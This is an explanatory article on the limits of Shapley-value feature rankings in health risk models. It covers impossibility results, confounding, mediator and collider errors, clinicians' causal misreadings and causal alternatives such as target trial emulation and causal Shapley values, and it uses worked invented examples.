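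Günther and colleagues propose an explanation card that shows a doctor when the plot can be trusted. The card covers a region defined by the patient's 50 nearest neighbors. For every patient in the region, the software varies age, records the change in the prediction and shifts the resulting curve to pass through that patient's dot on the Shapley plot. The card shows the highest and lowest of these curves as dotted lines. The plot is a fair guide to how the prediction responds to age if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose risk fell.

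The paper also bounds how far the model departs from an additive one. Among patients with the same value of a feature, that feature's Shapley values can still vary. If this variation averages at most $\varepsilon$ for each of the $d$ features, an additive model can match the predictions in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for 10 features. For 700 features at the same $\varepsilon$ it is 490, which is too large to be useful, so a model built on claims needs the dotted lines. User studies have not yet shown whether doctors interpret the cards correctly.

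### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, which applies to any method with two properties that SHAP has. The values add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and in an additive model each feature's value depends only on that feature's own function and background distribution.

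Someone may want to know whether a patient's prediction rises or falls as one feature varies within a small range around the patient's value. By the theorem, no rule based only on the Shapley values can be guaranteed to answer this better than guessing. If such a rule is treated as a diagnostic test, its guaranteed sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1.

For example, if a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. If the model gives a patient with three visits a score of 2, and the average score is 1, the Shapley value is 1. The score could rise or fall as visits increase around three, because the scores of patients with far fewer or far more visits could keep the average at 1 either way.

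The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the patient's value, and some of the background data lie outside that range. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the patient and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks usually meet the second assumption, but linear models don't. Boosted trees produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, though many small steps can approximate a slope. The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no features, which have no range to vary in, but the angina example shows that interactions can mislead a reader about those features too.

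Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance, since Shapley values could usually be right even without a guarantee. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the Shapley value gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets, changed features by up to a tenth of their range and recorded how the outputs moved. SHAP was little better than guessing at predicting which way the output would move or whether it was sensitive to the feature. On simple tabular data, methods that use only the model's slope near the patient could do better.

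The theorem rules out using a ranking, without further checks, to infer how the prediction would change if a patient's number of visits changed slightly. It is consistent with using the ranking only to describe how far features move predictions from a baseline.

### Features that settle a prediction but get no credit

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They construct functions in which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

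The same thing happens in this invented model, with a quarter of the patients in each cell:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| No prior admission | −2 | 2 |
| Prior admission | 1 | 1 |

For an older patient with a prior admission, the admission alone guarantees a score of 1, so age is irrelevant. The average score is 0.5 across all patients, 1 across those with a prior admission, and 1.5 across older patients. The admission therefore adds 0.5 if it is considered first and subtracts 0.5 if it is considered second, which averages to a Shapley value of zero. Age is credited with the full 0.5 difference between this patient's score and the overall average.

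According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), this happens because the expected values include parts of the data that are irrelevant to the prediction. Here, the scores of −2 and 2 belong to patients without an admission, yet they determine how the credit is split for a patient who had one.

How serious this is depends on whether relevance is the right standard. Relevance concerns which facts are enough to settle the prediction, while a Shapley value measures what separates this patient from the average. In the invented model, being older separates this patient from the average, because older patients score 1.5 on average and younger ones −0.5. But the Shapley values would mislead a doctor who wants to know what settled the score, or anyone who took the zero to mean that the model ignored the admission. Averaging over patients reduces the problem here, because the mean absolute value across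 all four cells is 0.5 for the admission and 1.0 for age, so the admission's value is no longer zero. Averaging is not guaranteed to help in general, and how often trained models behave like the constructed examples is still unknown.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes a partial repair that replaces the model with a yes-or-no function recording whether other inputs get the same prediction as the patient. In the invented model, this gives the admission all the credit and age none, but the paper notes that models with yes-or-no outputs can still produce misleading values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further by requiring a corrected score to be zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Such scores are suited to explaining what settled one decision, but they no longer divide up the gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction,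 which is what the usual ranking summarizes.

### Checking the model directly

The simplest way to find out how predictions respond to a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. The analyst takes a sample of patients, moves one feature through a range of plausible values while holding the rest fixed, and plots a curve for each patient. The analyst could then report, for example, that one more emergency visit raised the predicted risk for 92 percent of patients, by a median of 1.3 percentage points. With nested counts, the analyst should add the visit to the patient's record and recalculate every column that depends on it, to avoid impossible combinations of values.

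A different check shows whether the feature makes the model more accurate. The analyst retrains the model without it, repeats the tuning and compares the two models on held-out patients. The analyst has to remove overlapping columns together.

Brown and colleagues ran this check in reverse by adding a column that identified the doctor or other provider assigned to each patient. Across ten types of model, adding the column changed the AUC by between −0.0029 and +0.0015, and none of the changes was statistically significant, even though admission rates ranged from 24.3 to 39.9 percent among providers with at least 1,000 visits. CatBoost's AUC went from 0.8906 to 0.8911. The team calculated Shapley values only for the models without the provider column, so the column has no Shapley rank to compare with these changes.

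The rank could have been high despite the small change in AUC, as it was for the gene column in González's study. This is less likely in the Phoenix data, because the 66 providers average about 2,800 visits each, too many for a model to memorize individual outcomes.

The tiny change in AUC also doesn't prove that providers make the same decisions. The AUC measures how well the model orders all patients, and moving borderline cases up or down by a few percentage points barely affects it. Brown and colleagues attribute the range of admission rates to differences between the providers' patients. Comparing each provider's actual admissions with the number predicted by the model that omits provider identity would test this explanation more directly.

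When a feature ranks high but retraining without it does not lower accuracy, González's shuffling test can help show why. If the shuffled column ranks as high as the real one after retraining, the model is probably fitting noise. If shuffling sharply lowers the column's value, the real column carries information that other columns duplicate. In González's six tree-based models, the real HLA column had on average three times the share of the shuffled one. Removing the HLA column also lowered average balanced accuracy from 0.714 to 0.629 when the gene column had already been removed.

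### Using a ranking to audit a model

A tested ranking helps the analyst decide which of several hundred columns to inspect first. One problem to look for is leaked outcome information, where a feature contains facts recorded after the moment of prediction. A leaked feature often ranks near the top because it predicts the outcome well. For each leading feature, the analyst should find out when the record was created, not only which date it carries. In the Heidelberg study of prolonged hospital stays, for instance, the number of physical diagnosis codes ranked first in every department. If staff added those codes during the stay, longer stays gave them more time to do so. Retraining the model with a count of only the codes recorded by the first day would show how much of its accuracy depended on later ones. The kidney model may have a similar problem, because its influential features include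 the number of times staff measured a donor's blood pH. That count should stop when the kidneys are offered.

Coding errors can also show up among the leading features. Schliephacke and colleagues list a median of 0.78 for the lowest creatinine and 79.6 for the last creatinine, both labeled as micromoles per liter. The first figure is implausible in that unit but normal in milligrams per deciliter. A wrong label alone would not harm a tree model, but mixing the two units in one column would put the donors in the wrong order.

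The Phoenix ranking needs a similar check. Respiratory rate ranks first or second, and Brown and colleagues report that high rates push predictions toward admission. But the median rate in the test data was 16 for admitted patients and 18 for discharged ones, and the middle half of both groups lay between 16 and 18. The high rank might come from a few patients with very high rates, or from a recording habit, such as entering 18 by default for patients who look well. A table of admission rates for each recorded value would help distinguish these explanations.

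For sensitive features such as race or sex, a high rank is a good reason to investigate, but a low rank does not rule out a problem. The rank may be low because the analyst merged categories, as in the census experiments, or because other columns stand in for the sensitive one. To detect direct use of the sex column, an auditor can switch every patient's recorded sex, keep the other columns fixed and count how many predictions change. To look for indirect effects, the auditor can compare predicted with observed risk separately for women and men, which works even if the model has no column for sex.

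## Why a high-ranked feature need not be a cause

A feature ranking can be stable and describe the model accurately without showing how to keep anyone out of hospital. Changing a column and rerunning the model shows how the prediction responds, but the effect of changing a patient's drug or habit depends on the causes that produced the records. Analysts calculate Shapley values from the model and the data alone, and different causes can produce the same data. For example, if two conditions often occur together, the records can look identical whether the first causes the second or the second causes the first. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a causal reading needs a separate, explicit causal model.

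Interventional values do not show whether a feature causes the outcome, because the intervention changes only the model's inputs. According to Rozenfeld, Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values using two separate diagrams. One shows real-world causes, such as disease and treatment, producing the patient's outcome. The other shows those causes producing the recorded features, which the model then turns into a prediction. The intervention takes place in the second diagram, so changing a prescription column from 1 to 0 changes the record but not whether the patient takes the drug.

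*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives an example from employment services. A model rates a jobseeker as at high risk of long-term unemployment, and the explanation attributes the rating to the jobseeker being 56 or older. The age column did cause the high rating, but a caseworker is likely to conclude that being 56 or older keeps people out of work, which may or may not be true.

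### A simulation with known causes

It is hard to check a ranking against the true causes in real health records because nobody knows all of them. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, therefore simulated patients and chose the causes themselves. In their simulation, smoking causes hypertension, and hypertension, age and diabetes each cause kidney disease. Age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys.

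Carriero and colleagues trained XGBoost on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to diagnose kidney disease from smoking, hypertension, age and insulin. Diabetes was not among the model's features. On 100,000 other simulated patients, the model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80. In their TreeSHAP explanation of the predictions for the 20,000 training patients, insulin ranked first and smoking last. Age had the wrong sign, with older patients getting lower predictions.

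Smoking ranked last because hypertension is a mediator, a step between smoking and kidney disease. Suppose that half of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have hypertension, and that the risk of kidney disease is 20 percent with hypertension and 5 percent without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smokers then have a risk of 12.5 percent and non-smokers 8 percent. An accurate model with both columns predicts from hypertension alone, so the interventional value of smoking is zero for everyone, even though smoking raises the risk by 4.5 points. If the hypertension column were removed, smoking's values would no longer be zero. A health department would be wrong to cut its stop-smoking program because of the ranking.

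The sign of age reversed because being in hospital is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Selecting people by a collider can create or reverse an association between its causes. These invented figures show how:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With kidney disease | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| In hospital, with kidney disease | 25 | 50 |
| In hospital, without kidney disease | 19 | 180 |
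| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 57% | 22% |

Older people have twice the risk of kidney disease, but they also enter hospital for many other reasons. Among hospital patients, younger people are therefore more likely than older people to have the disease. Carriero and colleagues point out that this pattern is real among hospital patients and can be worth keeping in a model used in similar hospitals. A doctor who rejected the model because it links younger age to higher risk would be rejecting a model that works.

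Selection of this kind is common in administrative data. Discharge abstracts cover only people admitted to hospital. For their model of diabetes onset, Ravaut and colleagues excluded 191,999 people whose last recorded contact with the health system came too early. Illness and easy access to care both make later contact more likely, so this rule also selects on a common effect. The distortion may be small, because most people see a doctor eventually.

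Insulin ranked first because the model had no column for diabetes, which leads to both insulin use and kidney disease. Diabetes is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables, and insulin served as a marker for it. If the model had included the diagnosis, insulin would probably have lost most of its importance. Stopping insulin would not protect anyone's kidneys and would probably make patients with diabetes sicker.

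The simulation shows that all three errors can occur in a model that predicts well, but not how often they occur in practice, because Carriero and colleagues chose the causes to produce these errors. The researchers could explain each error only because they knew the causes, and they note that the task becomes far harder with hundreds of features.

### A drug that lowers risk but raises the prediction

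Confounding can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. Take 1,000 invented patients, some of whom use a drug that prevents hospital admissions:

| | Take the drug | Do not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 160 patients, 48 admissions (30%) | 40 patients, 16 admissions (40%) |
| Mild disease | 80 patients, 4 admissions (5%) | 720 patients, 72 admissions (10%) |
| All | 240 patients, 52 admissions (21.7%) | 760 patients, 88 admissions (11.6%) |

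The drug lowers the risk in both severity groups, assuming users and non-users of the same severity are otherwise alike. But doctors mostly prescribe it to severe patients, who make up two-thirds of users and only 5 percent of non-users. Users as a whole therefore have a higher risk than non-users.

Suppose a model's only input is the drug column. It predicts 21.7 percent for users and 11.6 percent for non-users, and the baseline is 14 percent. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the baseline, so the drug gets +7.7 points for every user and −2.4 for every non-user. The predictions are right on average, and a planner could use them to forecast admissions.

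The Shapley values would be a bad guide to prescribing. If a health system withdrew the drug, admissions among the 240 users would rise from 52 to 72, because the 160 severe patients would then have a 40 percent risk and the 80 mild patients a 10 percent risk. The model would instead predict a fall to about 28.

Adding a column for severity changes the drug's Shapley values, but the result depends on the value function:

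| Model and value function | Drug's value, severe user | Drug's value, mild user |
|---|---|---|
| Drug only | +7.7 | +7.7 |
| Drug and severity, interventional | −5.8 | −3.9 |
| Drug and severity, conditional | +2.8 | +1.6 |

The interventional values now have the right sign but still understate the drug's benefit, which is 10 points for severe patients and 5 for mild ones. This is partly because the baseline is a population in which 24 percent of people already take the drug. The conditional values remain positive because taking the drug suggests that a patient has severe disease.

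Real records seldom measure severity this well. Suppose a diagnosis code appears for only half of the severe patients, whether or not they take the drug, and for none of the mild ones. Among patients without the code, the risk is 17.5 percent for users and 10.8 percent for non-users, because many of the users are severe patients whom the code missed. For a user without the code, the interventional value of the drug is about +4.9 points. Including a severity column therefore does not guarantee that the sign is right.

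*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The paper explains the model's predictions with Integrated Gradients, which, like SHAP, measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline. In its sample explanation, the concentration of oxygen that staff were giving the patient contributed heavily to the high predicted risk. Another explanation listed changes that would take the patient out of the top 5 percent of risk, including a lower oxygen concentration. But staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe, so turning it down to lower the predicted risk could be dangerous.

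### What administrative features record

Factors other than disease severity can also link a feature to an outcome it doesn't cause. A claim for a blood test exists because a patient sought care, a clinician ordered the test and an insurer covered it. Each of these steps can itself predict the outcome.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well the ordering of a laboratory test predicts survival three years later. For 233 of 272 tests, having had the test, whatever the result, was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. They then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour and day of the order and the time since any previous test. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where at least one of the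 two helped.

The time of a white blood cell test can predict survival. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 percent. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, at 93.0 percent for low counts and 91.4 percent for high ones. Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is sick, so moving it to the afternoon would not help anyone live longer.

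In such a large dataset, even weak associations are statistically significant. Agniel and colleagues also analyzed each laboratory test separately, so a model that already has a patient's full history might gain less from timing. The finding still matters for claims data, which usually contain the bill for a test but not its result. A "number of blood tests" feature in a claims model can record only that someone ordered the tests and what those orders imply about the patient.

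Patients who receive more care are usually sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in the fourth of the classes anesthesiologists use to rate health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest class, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. Requiring a minimum amount of data therefore selects sicker patients. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also lists more frequent testing of sicker patients as a source of bias in its data.

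In the Boston data, however, 22 tests were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine checkups. People who attend checkups may be healthier or more careful to begin with. Care-seeking can also make unrelated conditions look like risk factors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. According to the checklist, none of them is relevant to stroke, and they mark people who use a lot of care.

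Payment rules affect which diagnoses enter the record. Agniel and colleagues note that reimbursement policy may influence a billing code more than the reason for the visit does. They cite a study in which paying practices to screen for depression led to many more new depression-related diagnoses. In a model trained on records spanning such a change, the depression code could have a different Shapley value afterwards, even if just as many people were depressed as before.

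Eligibility rules have a similar effect. Ontario's prescription claims mostly cover people aged 65 or over, so prescriptions can start to appear in someone's data at that age even if they take no new drugs. In the Ontario study of diabetes onset, only 23.4 percent of patients had any laboratory value, so the rank of a laboratory feature may partly reflect who got tested. The model also slightly overpredicted risk for people with many recorded contacts with the health system. It may have treated heavy use of care as a sign of illness, but the study does not test this.

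### When the outcome is a stand-in

The outcome column can have the same problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th could qualify depending on their doctor's input.

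At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on Black patients, so their predicted costs were too low for their level of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A feature ranking from a model of spending describes what predicts spending. Suppose that all patients are equally ill, that full care costs $10,000 a year, and that the 20 percent of patients with poor access receive only $6,000 of care. The average cost is $9,200, so poor access gets a Shapley value of −$3,200 for those patients. A reader who treated cost as a measure of illness would conclude that poor access protects health. If the model predicted illness instead, the value would be zero. In the Shenyang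 study of psychiatric hospital costs, payment method ranked first, perhaps because of what each type of insurance covers rather than how ill the patients were.

The remedy for this problem is to predict a better measure of need, such as the number of active conditions, although even this count depends on diagnoses that people with poor access may never receive. Deleting the access column would not solve the problem, because a column such as last year's costs would carry much of the same information.

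### Regression coefficients and the Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists made a similar mistake long before SHAP existed. The second table in a medical paper often lists adjusted estimates for the exposure under study and for all the other variables in the model. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the error of interpreting all these estimates as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke within ten years, adjusting for smoking and age:

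$$\text{log-odds of stroke}=b_0+b_1\cdot\text{HIV}+b_2\cdot\text{smoking}+b_3\cdot\text{age}$$

If age affects smoking, both affect the chance of HIV infection, and all three affect stroke, then the HIV coefficient, $b_1$, measures the total effect of HIV on stroke. The smoking coefficient, $b_2$, leaves out any effect that smoking has by making HIV infection more likely. The age coefficient, $b_3$, leaves out any effect that age has through smoking or HIV. All three coefficients describe causal effects, but only $b_1$ describes a total effect.

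The problem gets worse if an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks the factor's influence on that comparison. But the smoking coefficient now mixes the effect of smoking with that of the unmeasured factor. Adjusting for smoking, though necessary to estimate the effect of HIV, also biases the age coefficient. Smoking is a common effect of age and the unmeasured factor, so comparing people with the same smoking habits creates an association between age and the unmeasured factor.

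Shapley values have the same problem. In a linear model, the interventional value is the coefficient times the patient's distance from the mean, so it has a causal meaning only if the coefficient does. In the invented admission model used earlier, age has a coefficient of 0.05 per year, or 0.5 per decade. If an extra decade also brings an average of 0.2 more emergency visits and raises the chance of a prior admission by 5 percentage points, it adds roughly another 0.1 to the log-odds through those two columns, which the Shapley values attribute to visits and admissions.

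In a typical study of one exposure, researchers choose the other variables so that at least the main coefficient has a causal meaning. Developers of a risk model choose features for accuracy, so the model may have no coefficient with a causal meaning. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model adjusts every variable for the same set of other variables, although a confounder for one variable's effect may be a mediator or a collider for another's. Estimating the effect of a different exposure therefore generally requires a different model, according to *Reflection on modern methods*.

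Careful authors still commit the Table 2 fallacy, which is to read every coefficient in a regression model as the same kind of causal effect. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the problem with nearly three million California births, describes the practice as still common. A Shapley ranking makes the mistake even more tempting because it sorts all the features into one list, as if their bars measured the same thing. A bar's length also depends on how common the feature is, which is unrelated to how strongly the feature affects any one patient.

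### Whether clinicians should see explanations

A doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk will usually want to know why and what would lower the risk, which are both causal questions. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, 2026) argues that clinicians find it hard not to read explanations causally, and that this can lead them to trust a model too much when the explanation agrees with what they already believe, or to reject a good model when it conflicts with clinical knowledge. For example, a doctor might reject a good model on seeing the reversed sign of age in the kidney simulation.

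The paper argues that trust in a model should rest on evidence that it works. Validation studies check whether the model's predictions are accurate for new patients, and impact studies check whether using it improves medical decisions. A hospital can run both kinds of study without knowing how the model combines its features.

Carriero and colleagues agree that explanations are a poor basis for judging whether a model makes medical sense or for advising patients, but they see good reasons to produce them, including auditing, exploring data and suggesting hypotheses. Auditing is a strong reason because leaked outcome information usually makes the model look accurate on the test data too, so ordinary validation can miss it.

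Neither approach would necessarily have exposed the cost algorithm's bias. The algorithm predicted costs well by some measures, and a list of its top features might have looked reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, in effect validating the model against the outcome that mattered.

Explanations are most worth keeping for developers and auditors, who can follow up a suspicious feature in the data. A doctor treating a patient has to act on one prediction and has little time to investigate it, so the case against explanations is strongest in that setting.

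Some people read feature attributions causally. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, some participants who saw bar charts of feature importance assumed that the features were causes. One participant, working on a health example, said the chart shows the most important factors, "so you could target the biggest factors."

The evidence on clinicians is less direct. Brown, Oguss and colleagues showed five high-risk cases to 39 nurses and physicians and asked which five features best indicated that each patient was at high risk. The clinicians could revise their lists after seeing each explanation. Feature attributions affected the lists more than the other two types of explanation did, and they most increased clinicians' trust in the model and reported understanding of it. Information about the model changed what clinicians thought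 was important about the patient. The study did not test whether the revised lists were more accurate, and because all five patients were at high risk, it couldn't show whether explanations help clinicians spot a false alarm.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that 63 surgeons and physicians accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. This suggests that clinicians want medical reasons, which SHAP values do not provide. However, greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is good.

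Clinicians' own reports are a weak guide to whether they have understood an explanation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method, using a cancer risk tool. Medical students and members of the public rated the simpler method higher for comprehension and trust, but this seems to have been largely because they preferred text to charts. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians looked longer at unsafe AI recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not pay noticeably more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Their reports of how useful the explanations were did not match how much they looked at them.

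Some clinicians also want to know what would change a prediction. In interviews with cardiovascular professionals for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most agreed that SHAP was excellent for a quick overview. Eight favored combining types of explanation, for example by adding counterfactuals, which show how changing a patient's data would change the prediction. Counterfactuals are even easier to misread as causal than SHAP values. For the drug-only model, a counterfactual would show a user's predicted risk falling from 21.7 to 11.6 percent without the drug, even though stopping the drug would raise the user's actual risk.

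An experiment could test how often clinicians mistake a feature's Shapley value for a causal effect, and whether a one-line warning prevents the mistake. Researchers could show one group of clinicians the drug-only model's Shapley plot and ask whether withdrawing the drug would raise or lower admissions. A second group could answer the same question after seeing the plot with a note that doctors mainly prescribe the drug to severely ill patients.

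## What to do when the question is causal

A health system that wants to know whether a drug keeps patients out of hospital should estimate the drug's effect directly. The analyst names one exposure, one outcome and one comparison, writes down the assumed causes, and compares patients who are alike in whatever affects both the exposure and the outcome. Some researchers have instead built causal assumptions into Shapley values. These methods correct particular errors, but the share of a prediction assigned to a feature can still be far from the effect of changing that feature.

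### Estimating the effect of one exposure

The invented drug in the previous section lowered the risk of admission, yet its users entered hospital more often than non-users because doctors mostly prescribed it to severe patients. One way to study such a drug is target trial emulation. The analyst designs the randomized trial that would answer the question, then imitates each part of it in the records. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, list the parts, which might look like this in claims data:

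| Part of the trial | Version for the drug |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with the disease and no prescription for the drug in the past year |
| Treatment strategies | Start the drug now, or do not start it |
| Assignment | Random in the trial; in the records, adjustment for severity and other common causes |
| Follow-up | One year from the date of eligibility |
| Outcome | First hospital admission |
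| Comparison | Difference in one-year risk |

To choose the adjustment variables, the analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Severity has arrows to both the drug and admission, so it is a confounder and the analysis must adjust for it. A blood pressure reading from after the first prescription may be a mediator, so the analysis should not adjust for it. The analyst bases the arrows mainly on clinical knowledge. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that a graph also implies that certain variables are independent, which the analyst can check in the data.

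The adjustment is simple in this example. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 have severe disease and 800 have mild disease. If everyone took the drug, the risk would be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 percent. If nobody took it, the risk would be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percent. The drug therefore lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, even though the raw risk is 10 points higher among users than among non-users. For current users, who are mostly severe patients, the reduction is 8.3 points, so the analyst also has to specify which patients the question is about.

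Adjustment can only use what the records contain. If a diagnosis code marks only half of the severe patients, adjusting for that code gives an increase of 5 points, and the drug looks harmful again. Comparing the drug with another drug for the same disease may reduce this problem, because patients in both groups then had a reason for treatment.

### Choosing when follow-up starts

In a randomized trial, patients qualify, receive their treatment assignment and begin follow-up at about the same time. In claims data, the analyst has to align these times, and mistakes can matter as much as confounding. One study compared people who had taken statins, a cholesterol drug, for more than four years with non-users and found an odds ratio for lung cancer of 0.23, an implausibly large benefit. People had to live long enough to become long-term users, which favored the statin group. A later analysis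 compared people starting statins with people not starting them and found a hazard ratio for cancer of 1.02, essentially no effect.

Hormone therapy allows a cleaner comparison because two analyses used the same data. The first included women already taking hormones and suggested that the therapy protected against coronary heart disease. Women whom the therapy had harmed early on were less likely to be in that group. A randomized trial then found a higher risk with the therapy, as did the second analysis, which compared women who started the therapy with women who did not.

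Such design errors are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies, 70 percent of which had at least one. It also describes TARGET, a reporting guideline for target trial emulations that makes these errors easier to spot.

Good design brings the results of observational studies closer to those of real trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulations with the trials they imitated. The correlation between the estimated effects was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs with the most similar designs. Only half of all pairs agreed on statistical significance. Every emulation came after its trial, so the analysts could have known what result to expect. When no trial exists, an emulation's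 result may be further from what a trial would find.

The 50 emulations in claims data gave effect ratios about 11 percent lower than the trials did. Wang and colleagues call this an underestimate of the treatment effect, but they coded all outcomes as unfavorable events, so a lower ratio would make a treatment look more protective. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) argues that "emulation" is too strong a term because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

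### Why one ranking cannot cover every exposure

A Shapley ranking comes from one model and one set of patients, but in a causal analysis each exposure needs its own adjustment variables, as the Table 2 fallacy illustrates. The eligible patients and the start of follow-up also change with the exposure.

Some features, such as age, do not correspond to any clear intervention. Others correspond to several. A health system could reduce emergency visits by opening evening clinics or by closing an emergency department, and these would probably have very different effects on health. "The effect of emergency visits" is therefore not a causal question until the analyst specifies the intervention.

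A ranking can still suggest what to study. If a drug or a missed follow-up appointment ranks unexpectedly high, the analyst can draw a graph for that exposure and design a study of it, preferably using patients who did not contribute to the ranking. For diabetic kidney disease, *Machine learning model based on routine blood and biochemical parameters* starts with a Shapley analysis and then tests one feature, a measure of long-term blood sugar, with Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants that influence a trait as a natural experiment. A low rank does not justify abandoning a hypothesis, since smoking ranked last in the kidney simulation even though it caused the disease.

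### Shapley values that follow a causal graph

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, changed the value function so that setting one feature also changes the features it affects in the real world:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The *do* notation means that someone sets the features in $S$ to the patient's values rather than observing them. The other inputs can respond to this change, whereas with interventional values they do not.

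Let $x_1$ be a patient's number of chronic conditions and $x_2$ the number of emergency visits, both in standard deviations from the mean. Each unit of $x_1$ raises $x_2$ by 0.6. The model, $f(x)=x_2$, uses only visits. The patient has a value of 1 on both features.

| What is known | Interventional prediction | Causal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Conditions only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Visits only | 1 | 1 |
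| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional values are 0 for conditions and 1 for visits. For causal values, conditions add 0.6 if they come first and nothing if they come second, which averages to 0.3. Visits add 1 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, which averages to 0.7. The 0.3 is entirely an indirect effect, because conditions change the prediction only through visits. Heskes and colleagues show how to split any causal value into direct and indirect parts.

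Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects. They fill in unknown features the same way conditional Shapley values do. When conditions always come before visits, conditions get 0.6 and visits get 0.4.

The same correlation could have another origin. Perhaps some patients seek care more readily and so collect both more diagnoses and more visits. Setting the number of conditions would then leave visits unchanged, and the causal values would return to 0 and 1. The values for conditions and visits under four possible explanations are:

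| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions raise visits | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Visits raise conditions | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Common cause | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Each raises the other | 0, 1 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Neither the interventional nor the conditional values change from row to row, because neither depends on the direction of cause. Asymmetric values are the same whether two features share a common cause or influence each other. They can also change when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model predicts 1 if a patient has exactly one of two diagnoses, and 0 otherwise. Half of patients have each diagnosis, and the two are independent. For a patient with only one diagnosis, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst declares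 that the first diagnosis precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the second, while the causal values stay at 1/4.

Analysts can compute causal Shapley values without a complete causal graph. They can sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order and state whether correlations within each group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. In administrative data, age and sex would come before diagnoses and visits. Diagnoses and visits are harder to order relative to each other, because illness leads to visits and visits produce diagnosis codes. The published implementation also assumes that features are normally distributed, which is a poor fit for claims data.

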